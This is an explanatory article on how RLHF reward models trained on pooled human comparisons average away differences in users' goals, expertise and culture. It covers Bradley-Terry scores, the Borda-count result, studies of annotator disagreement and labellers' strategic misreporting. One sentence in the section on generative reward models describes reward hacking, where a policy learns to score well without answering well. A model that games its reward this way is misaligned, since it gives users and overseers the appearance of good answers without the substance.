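# Context-sensitivity of reward models trained on averaged human comparisons

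## How a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. The language model, called the policy in this role, is then trained to earn high scores. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, which OpenAI made the default model of its commercial service. The method remains in use, often as one stage among several. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, places it after two stages of reinforcement learning on other tasks,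 to improve instruction-following and general conversation quality.

The comparisons usually come from many people, and developers merge them without recording who made each choice or for what purpose. Pooling them is a practical way to gather a lot of human judgement. But an answer that suits one person can fail another, and a single score learned from everyone's choices may not adjust to a user's goal, expertise, culture or time horizon.

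### From a choice to a score

In one example prompt, a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe. Answer A explains the limits in plain words and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B gives dosing by body weight and a list of contraindications in clinical shorthand. A labeller, someone the developer pays to compare answers, picks A.

The labeller need not be the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers and told about 40 contractors to infer what each customer wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The contractors could not see where an answer would be used. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves and chose between two replies at every turn. They could also mark how strongly they preferred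 one reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that it is near-universal practice to record only a chosen and a rejected answer in the training example, whatever scale the labeller used. So the record of the painkiller comparison contains the prompt, answer A as the chosen answer and answer B as the rejected one, and nothing about the labeller.

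The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such records to scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, derives it from the idea that every item has a positive strength and wins a contest in proportion to its share of the two strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the probability that a person prefers A to B for prompt *x* is

P(A over B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))).

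The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. Solving the formula for this difference gives the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the score difference is about 1.0. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 90% win rate gives about 2.2.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it lowers the loss

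L = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)))],

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one. With a gap of 1.0 in A's favour, a person who chooses A adds 0.31 to the loss and a person who chooses B adds 1.31. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the average loss reaches its minimum at a gap of almost exactly 1.0. A wider gap would gain a little on the 73 and lose more on the 27.

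The same gap can describe two different crowds. In one, all hundred people lean slightly towards A and would choose it about three times in four. In the other, 73 people always want A and 27 always want B. The loss does not distinguish between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting the formula to mixed choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which each wins against the others. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' predicted probabilities closely matched real choices on helpfulness data, but a model that correctly predicts that 73% of a crowd will choose A can still be wrong about everyone in the other 27%. OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), acknowledges that the average labeller's preference is often the wrong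 target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group.

### From a score to a policy

The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards answers that score well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted from the score a penalty for drifting from the original model, weighted by a coefficient β. The penalty preserves some variety in the answers and keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

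This step can turn a moderate majority among labellers into a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the ideal policy under such a penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A score gap of 1.0 therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(1/β). With β at 1, the factor is 2.7, and a policy that began indifferent would give A 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues set β at 0.05 in their main runs, which makes the factor nearly half a billion. Real training only approximates this ideal, but with β this small the policy still tends to favour A more heavily than the labellers did.

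A reward model can also be used to choose between answers, with no further training. In best-of-N selection, the language model drafts N answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. (The term also refers to a test in which a reward model must pick the right answer out of N.) Stiennon and colleagues tried values of N up to 512, and Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 while collecting data. If each draft gets the same score whether a nurse or a patient is asking, best-of-N picks the same draft for both.

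### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output a single number for each answer. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces this number. Surveys such as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) contrast this design with generative reward models, which can write a critique as part of the judgement.

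Several recent open models rely on generative reward models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training one on HelpSteer3 (a public set of human comparisons), votes from a public chatbot-comparison site and synthetic safety examples. The paper's stated reason is that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy learns to score well without answering well. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model to compare every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and averages scores on separate criteria to get the reward instead of using one overall verdict.

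Rafailov and colleagues did away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, rearranges the formula for the ideal policy so that the score becomes

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer *y*, and π_ref is the same probability under the original model. The last term is equal for both answers and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Developers can then train the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, and the ratio acts as an implicit reward model.

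These designs differ in cost and in how well they generalise, but all of them can be trained on pooled comparisons. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss, so it also averages people's preferences. A generative reward model can reason about a nurse's needs if the prompt mentions a nurse, but otherwise it has to guess, as other reward models do. Scoring by separate criteria makes the standards visible, though someone must still decide how much each one counts for a particular user.

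### Four cases in which context matters

Context here means anything about the user or the situation that affects which answer is better. It matters most when it causes a preference reversal, making the better of two answers the worse one. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that many comparisons, perhaps most, can be reversed this way. Their examples suggest three of the four cases below.

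- Goal. Somebody asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. For a school nutrition project, the better essay has verified facts about nutrition. For a piece about the food industry, it has the economics.
- Expertise. A patient who asks the painkiller question needs answer A. A nurse who types the same words may need answer B.
- Culture. A guest asks whether to finish everything on the plate. The polite course in one country may be a small rudeness in another.
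- Time horizon. Somebody asks whether to leave a steady job for a friend's new business. Warm encouragement pleases on the day, and a month later the same person may wish the answer had gone through the finances.

The job question differs from the others because the missing information, how the advice will turn out, does not yet exist when the labeller chooses. In the other cases, the user can state the missing profession, country or purpose before the answer arrives. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that people's preferences drift during and after labelling, which is awkward for a method that collects a judgement once and trains on it repeatedly.

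### Hidden context and ignored context

A reward model can misjudge which answer a nurse would prefer because nothing in its input shows that she is a nurse. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Suppose 70% of the people who ask the painkiller question are patients, who always prefer A, and 30% are nurses, who always prefer B. The best-fitting reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 in favour of A, for patients and nurses alike. More comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. A larger model would not help either, since no function of the prompt and the answer can rank the same two answers differently for the same prompt. In practice, the wording of a prompt often contains clues about the user (ward abbreviations suggest a nurse), so Pitis and colleagues treat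 a prompt as a partial description of what the user wants.

The other failure is underusing context that is in the prompt. The prompt now begins by identifying the user as a nurse on a cardiac ward, but the model still scores A higher. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefit from added context but sometimes fail to give it full weight. One plausible reason is that when context seldom changes which answer wins in the training data, a model can reach a low loss while making little use of it. In the one earlier dataset that attached contexts to comparisons, preferences with the context correlated highly with preferences without it.

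Pitis and colleagues also put the distinction into an inequality. Let Δ_c be the true difference in value between two answers in the user's actual context *c*. Let Δ̂_c be the reward model's estimate when it has that context, and Δ̂_ĉ its estimate under the context *ĉ* that it assumes instead. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The term |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| is the error that remains when the model has the right context, and |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ| is the error from assuming the wrong one. If a reward model's output did not depend on context, the second term would be zero and all of the error would be in the first.

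The two failures therefore call for different tests and different remedies. To test for ignored context, a researcher holds the prompt and both answers fixed, changes only the statement about the user, and checks whether the ranking changes. That experiment can't be used to find out what the original labellers had in mind. To find hidden context, a researcher must go back to people, record who they are and what they want, and check whether their choices differ accordingly. Fixing hidden context requires new information, from the user or from better records. Fixing ignored context requires training on examples in which the stated context determines which answer is preferred, because adding a user profile to the input doesn't help if the reward model disregards profiles.

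### Early figures on agreement

If context often decides which answer is better, labellers who lack it or imagine different users should often disagree, and they do. In the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Bai and colleagues found about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and Pitis and colleagues give about 65% as typical. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of comparisons in one task and 46% in another. These are historical figures from small teams that worked mostly in English.

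An agreement rate does not reveal why people disagree. At least three different situations produce a rate of 73%:

- Everyone has the same underlying preference but errs at random, choosing the favoured answer 84% of the time.
- Nobody errs, but 84% of people want one answer and 16% want the other.
- Everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest.

Careless labelling explains the first, and a real difference between people explains the second. Either could explain the third. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows how much an average can conceal. Its annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and voted unanimously on another. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 48% of the time on the split pair and always on the other, for an average agreement of 74%.

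Some of the disagreement looks like noise. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%, though discussion can correct mistakes or settle what the summary is for. *Safe RLHF* (2023) suggests that labellers also apply different standards. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% when they judged helpfulness alone and 66.53% when they judged safety alone, which still left about a third of paired judgements in conflict.

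Ouyang and colleagues offer the best early evidence that the problem is not large. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the held-out group. But all five groups came from one team that had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test could not show how well the scores would suit people with other purposes or backgrounds. To separate noise from real difference, researchers would need to have the same person judge a pair more than once, or have several people judge it and give their reasons. Ouyang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, collected only one label for most comparisons, to save money or gather more comparisons, so their data cannot show whether people disagreed about those pairs.

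## Mathematical results on fitting one score to many people

Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed mathematically which answers get the highest scores, assuming that people really do want different things and that training works perfectly. They found that the top-scoring answer may be neither the one most people prefer nor the one with the highest expected utility (the average benefit across everybody).

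### The Borda count theorem

Their model takes one prompt and a finite list of possible answers. Each person has a hidden context *z*, such as an income, a profession or a purpose, and *u(a,z)* is the utility of answer *a* to someone in that context. People choose whichever of two answers has the higher utility for them, or either with equal probability if the utilities are equal. The reward model is not given *z*. It can learn only *p(a,b)*, the share of people who choose *a* over *b*, from pooled comparisons. The analysis makes three idealising assumptions: the comparisons are unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and training can give each answer any score, regardless of the other answers' scores.

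Under these conditions, Bradley-Terry training gives *a* a higher score than *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the other answers on the list. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century.

The proof looks at the lowest point of the loss. Raising r(a) slightly affects every comparison that includes *a*, and the slope of the loss in that direction is proportional to the wins the model predicts for *a* minus the wins *a* actually has. At the minimum the slope is zero, so for every answer *a*

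Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = Σ p(a,c),

where both sums run over all the other answers *c*. In other words, an answer's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its observed wins. Now suppose that *a* wins more often than *b* overall but has a score no higher than *b*'s. Its predicted chances against every shared opponent are then no better than *b*'s, and against *b* itself they are at most even, so its predicted total cannot exceed *b*'s. But the predicted totals equal the observed ones, and *a*'s observed total is larger. The contradiction means that the scores must follow the order of the win totals.

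Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They also use it to show that, in the ideal case, training the policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that increases with its Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data, using options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its number. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was twice its number for half the people and zero for the other half, so expected utility rose steadily across the whole range. The Borda count rose to about 0.9 just below the 0.8 mark and then dropped to 0.45, because options that were worthless to half the people lost half their comparisons with options below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

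### Three worked examples

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions and learns from their choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20%, who are low-income, gain 10. The expected utility of mentioning the grant is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2. But 80% of students choose the answer without it, so the learned score difference is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and training steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant. The score difference would still be −1.39 if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

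Noisier choices would help a little. If each student chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own utilities, the better-off students would pick the grant answer 27% of the time and the others would pick it almost always. The grant answer's overall share would rise to about 42%, and the score difference would shrink to −0.34 but would still have the wrong sign.

When there are only two answers, the Borda count agrees with the majority. With three, it may not. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, for an average win rate of 0.6. B loses to A but beats C every time, and averages 0.7. Solving the equations above puts B's score 0.31 above A's and C's score 1.24 below A's, with these predictions:

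| Comparison | People who choose the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores match each answer's total wins but predict that B beats A, although 60% of labellers prefer A. If labellers had never seen C, A's score would have been higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, with no change in anyone's opinion of A or B. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other option head to head a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to select such winners among the known defects that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

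C could be just a slightly clumsier rewording of B, which would fit both groups' rankings because people would place it right below B. Language models produce many phrasings of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to such near-duplicates.

A would come first if its supporters made up more than two-thirds of the population. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove a general condition. With *n* answers, the fitted score is guaranteed to reproduce one group's whole ranking if that group's share of the data exceeds (n − 1)/(n + m), where *m* is the smallest number of answers that the group places between any two answers on which people disagree. Here *n* is 3 and *m* is 0, which gives two-thirds. With a hundred answers and *m* at 0, the group's share must exceed 99% for the guarantee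 to hold. When *m* is 0, a bare majority is therefore guaranteed to determine the whole ranking only if there are two answers.

In the last example, half the people who ask whether to leave a steady job want encouragement, and half want a look at the finances. Each answer wins 50% of the time, so the score difference is zero. A real reward model seldom gives two answers exactly equal scores, because it computes them from features that also matter on other prompts. If longer or more confident answers won on those prompts, length or tone may decide the ranking here. This last step is an inference from how reward models generalise, and the theorem does not cover it. If it is right, even a small difference from such features could matter. With the penalty coefficient of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by about seven.

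### Comparison with expected utility

Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the population average for that answer plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do rank answers by expected utility if the deviations for different answers are independent draws from the same distribution and that distribution meets a mild requirement on its shape. Reactions to one answer are then no stronger or more lopsided than reactions to another, and the answer that wins more often is also better on average. Hasty reading might produce deviations roughly like this.

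The grant example doesn't meet the condition. If the answer without grant information is worth zero to everyone, its deviations are all zero, while the deviations for the other answer are −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest. The painkiller question doesn't meet it either, because its deviations aren't independent. Someone who values the clinical answer unusually highly is likely to be a nurse and to value the plain one less.

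An answer can get the top score without having the highest expected utility, even if a majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. Answer A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everybody. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers the answer with the higher expected utility in each of the three pairs. But B has an average win rate of 0.65 and A has 0.6, so B gets the top score with less than half of A's expected utility.

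A different training method would not solve the problem in general, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. For example, suppose two populations choose between A, which is worth nothing to anyone, and B. In the first population, B is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In the second, B is worth +1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so their data are identical regardless of the number of comparisons. An algorithm that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore misjudge B's average value in at least one population. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that designers should not treat learned scores as expected utilities.

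Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that noise in people's choices does not restore the missing information about strength of feeling when each person supplies a single comparison. Noise does carry some of this information, since people waver between answers they value almost equally and are consistent when they care. In their construction, a small minority values one special answer highly and gets nothing from the rest, while a large majority slightly prefers all the others. They choose the group sizes so that every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. The special answer has by far the highest average utility if feelings are strong enough, but the comparisons would look the same whichever answer was special. This happens because a person's rate of choosing an answer levels off near 100%, so very strong preferences look much like fairly strong ones.

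Several judgements from the same person can reveal more than a single judgement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough in some models with additional structure. Both approaches need a record of which judgements came from the same person. Developers often split rankings into separate pairs before training, and they lose this information if they then pool the pairs without recording who made them.

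### Strong preferences and misreporting

Siththaranjan and colleagues also express the Borda count in a form that allows a direct comparison with expected utility:

expected utility of a = average over z of u(a,z),

Borda count of a = average over z of F_z(u(a,z)).

Here F_z converts the utility of an answer *a* into a rank. The rank is the share of all answers that a person in context *z* values less than *a*, with ties (including *a* itself) counting half. With the two answers in the grant example, each person's favourite contributes 0.75 and the other 0.25. A low-income student's gain of 10 therefore enters the average as 0.75, as does a well-off student's gain from avoiding an extra paragraph. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped and compresses the extremes most.

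This compression hurts the students who need the grant, but it can also protect a population from a few people with extreme preferences. Suppose one person in a thousand would lose 10,000 from an answer and everyone else would gain 1. The expected utility is about −9, so a system that maximised it would let that one person overrule the other 999, but the Borda count would not. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Whether the compression is good depends on whether the strong feelings reflect real need. Halpern and colleagues add that the Borda count tends to select compromises that few people strongly object to. Critics complain that it therefore ranks bland options above distinctive ones.

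Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, A's supporters prefer B to C, and saying so helps B win. If a third of them claimed to prefer C, B's win rate against C would drop from 100% to 80%, and its average from 0.7 to 0.6, level with A's. A few more such claims would put A first. To do this deliberately, labellers would need some idea of how other people vote and a reason to care about the outcome. Paid contractors may lack these, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a product they depend on could have both.

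*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two other methods of combining preferences, both designed for people with diverse preferences, are also open to manipulation. Under one of them, a single labeller who overstates a preference about an otherwise irrelevant feature can, in the worst case, eliminate nearly all of the average benefit. But any method under which no labeller can ever gain by lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where *k* is the number of labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting, to show that such a method must either always follow one fixed labeller or only ever choose between two fixed options.

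Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) qualify this result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They study a policy that samples its answers with the probabilities learned from the labels. When labels are noisy, labellers can gain by exaggerating. For example, someone who would honestly choose A 70% of the time gains by choosing it every time. When everyone's labels are fully consistent, no one can exaggerate further. The policy then behaves as if it drew a labeller at random for each question and followed that person's choice, so a lie matters only when the liar is drawn, and then it gives the liar a worse answer. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in a known set of features and that users ask the same questions the labellers saw. The result also depends on the sampling. If a policy is trained hard enough to give the top-scoring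 answer almost every time, A's supporters in the example above would again gain from lying about C.

### Relaxing the assumptions

No real dataset has unlimited comparisons. For most prompts, a developer has one label on one pair of answers, which is too little to measure win rates or compute Borda counts. The reward model has to generalise from other data, and Halpern and colleagues distinguish between generalising to new answers, to new prompts and to people outside the group of labellers. The theorem therefore describes what training would approach with enough data and a flexible enough model, but it doesn't predict the score of a particular answer. The way developers prepare labels can also change the rule. If they collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, the scores follow the number of head-to-head contests that an answer wins (the Copeland rule), and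 A would beat B in the three-answer example.

Uniform sampling of pairs is just as unrealistic, but the theorem extends easily to pairs of answers drawn independently from the same source. The scores then rank answers by their average win rate against drafts from that source, so common answers count for more as opponents. In the three-answer example, if the source produces A and B equally often, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the drafts. The ranking therefore depends partly on which model wrote the drafts and how developers selected them. In part of Bai and colleagues' data, for example, crowdworkers compared answers already filtered by best-of-N selection.

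Gölz and colleagues show that results can be much worse when some pairs of answers are compared far more often than others. In one construction, nearly every comparison includes a popular answer C, and labellers rarely see A against B. The best-fitting scores predict comparisons with C well but put A and B in the wrong order. If the original language model hardly ever produces C, training the policy is mainly a choice between A and B, where the scores are least reliable. When the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, there is no limit to how far the policy's average utility can fall below the best achievable. The concern also applies to public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' choices, using the same formula, and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

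If each answer's score can be set independently and data is unlimited, pooled training keeps any preference that everybody shares. Lin and Brown prove this for safety: if all users prefer every safe course of action to every unsafe one, the learned reward ranks them that way too. But in practice, one set of parameters produces all the scores, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that when a reward model is linear in fixed features, the best fit can rank A below B even though every annotator prefers A. This can happen because training selects the parameters that best fit all the comparisons together, and a unanimous pair may differ only in a feature that has little effect on the total fit. For example, if a reward model could measure only length and people usually preferred shorter answers, it would misjudge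 every pair in which they agreed on the longer one. Later work extends the result to richer models.

These proofs show that a failure can happen, but not that it is common. Lin and Brown trained a neural reward model on simulated movement tasks in which one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others. The model still scored safe movements above unsafe ones, so sharing parameters did not prevent it from learning the shared preference in that test. However, it gave too much reward to the speeds or directions that the majority favoured.

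### The size of the loss in practice

The theorems take the population as given, so they can show that a score will be wrong for certain mixtures of people, but not how often such mixtures occur, how much the losing side would have gained, or how much of the supposedly hidden context the prompt reveals. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this last problem when they combined Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to create hidden context for an experiment. The prompts in the two sets differed so much that reward models could infer which standard applied and adjust to it. The researchers had to relabel half the data by the opposite standard to hide the context properly.

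Wojtowicz and colleagues made a partial estimate using real choices, including those of 2,387 annotators who had compared language-model answers. In theory, letting a randomly drawn person decide each question can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. The worst case is a small group with a very strong preference against a large majority with a weak one, as in the grant example. None of their four datasets had that pattern, and the rule lost only a limited part of the best possible average benefit. However, some annotators were still worse off than if the system had chosen between the answers at random, both under that rule and under a simulation of ordinary RLHF.

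The estimate depends on how the researchers measured benefit. They inferred each annotator's utilities from that person's own pairwise choices, using a Bradley-Terry model with 15 features, and compared them across people. In such data, a student who always picks the answer about grants because they need one to attend college would seem to care as much as a student who always picks the shorter answer out of mild impatience.

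## Studies of how human preferences vary with purpose and expertise

Averaging people's comparisons does harm only if they disagree for lasting reasons, such as different purposes or knowledge. If most disagreement came from careless reading, averaging would be sensible. Telling the two apart requires separate judgements of the same pair from several people, which few public datasets include.

### Ten sources of disagreement

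Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets, whose prompts came mainly from real conversations with chatbots. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the helpfulness of both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers treated the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. People preferred different answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

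The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The answers follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
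| Response style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity, or how much knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
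| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some people miss or mind less | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most of the disagreement, and annotation errors much less. The painkiller question belongs under complexity, which plays a part in only a tenth of the disputes. Disputes caused by differences in purpose are harder to count. Underspecified prompts account for about a fifth of disputes, but a preference for a short answer may also come from a purpose, such as needing a fact in the middle of a conversation, or from habit, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels. The annotators were also judging answers to other people's questions, so some who shared the same tastes may have disagreed about what the user wanted.

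### Scores for agreed and disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset. The models did not learn to give disputed pairs smaller score gaps than agreed ones, as in principle they should. The MultiPref model fitted to majority choices gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, 80% on disputed pairs, and 82% on pairs where people on both sides had strong preferences.

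Training on every individual judgement made the model less confident overall, but its average confidence was still almost the same for agreed pairs (67%) and disputed pairs (66%). On HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident about disputed pairs (72%) than agreed ones (75%). In both datasets, the size of the gap between the two responses' scores identified disputed pairs no better than chance. Training a policy on these scores would push it towards one side of a dispute about as hard as towards an answer that everybody wants.

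Features such as length may have determined the scores when people disagreed, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their reward models had 8 billion parameters and predicted individual choices correctly only 65% to 68% of the time, so larger models trained on more data might do better. But a language model prompted to act as a judge behaved similarly on MultiPref, picking a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on.

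### Are the preferences real?

Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, but did not test whether the same person would make the same choice again. The ICML position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often would not. Decades of survey research have found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If labellers do the same, a reward model that adapted to each labeller would partly be adapting to answers that don't reflect stable preferences.

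Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from many countries, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt ratings at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 32% were opinions formed on the spot. Those shares apply only to cases selected for inconsistency. Among all 683 pairs of identical or very similar items rated by the same person, 20% differed by 15 points or more.

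The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two prompts had equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

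This is a serious objection to treating every disagreement as a difference in values, but the 18.6% figure has limits. It concerns the harmfulness of prompts, whereas reward models usually train on choices between answers. It also does not show that the discarded ratings were noise. If inconsistent raters are also more lenient, removing them changes whose standards the majority reflects, much as leaving out patients would change the answer to the painkiller question. The scale could also explain part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and accept that choices between clearly better and worse answers probably rest on stable preferences.

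### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions can separate noise from stable differences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

D_different − D_same = τ/2.

Here D_different is the chance that two people disagree about a pair, and D_same is the chance that one person gives different answers when asked twice. The quantity τ measures lasting disagreement. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, τ is the variance of people's long-run averages. It is zero if everyone has the same average, and one if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B.

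The formula gives different results for two of the populations described earlier, both with 73% agreement. In one, everybody shares a preference but errs 16% of the time. Someone asked twice contradicts themselves 27% of the time, as often as two people contradict each other, so the difference is zero. In the other, 84% of people always want one answer and 16% always want the other. Nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is the full 27 points.

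Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish these populations. Even repeated comparisons leave one ambiguity, because people who have no preference but must choose anyway look the same as people who choose erratically. Saravanan and colleagues show that an option to abstain is needed to tell them apart.

The proof assumes that a person's two judgements are independent once their stable tendencies are accounted for. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it will seem more consistent than they are, so it helps to leave days or weeks between sessions. People can also disagree consistently without needing different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would pass every test of consistency, even if the researchers meant something else.

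Few studies of language-model answers have included repeats, and the results are mixed:

- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test with people's own ChatGPT queries. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent.
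- *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, had experts judge examples again after at least two weeks and found their preferences stable.

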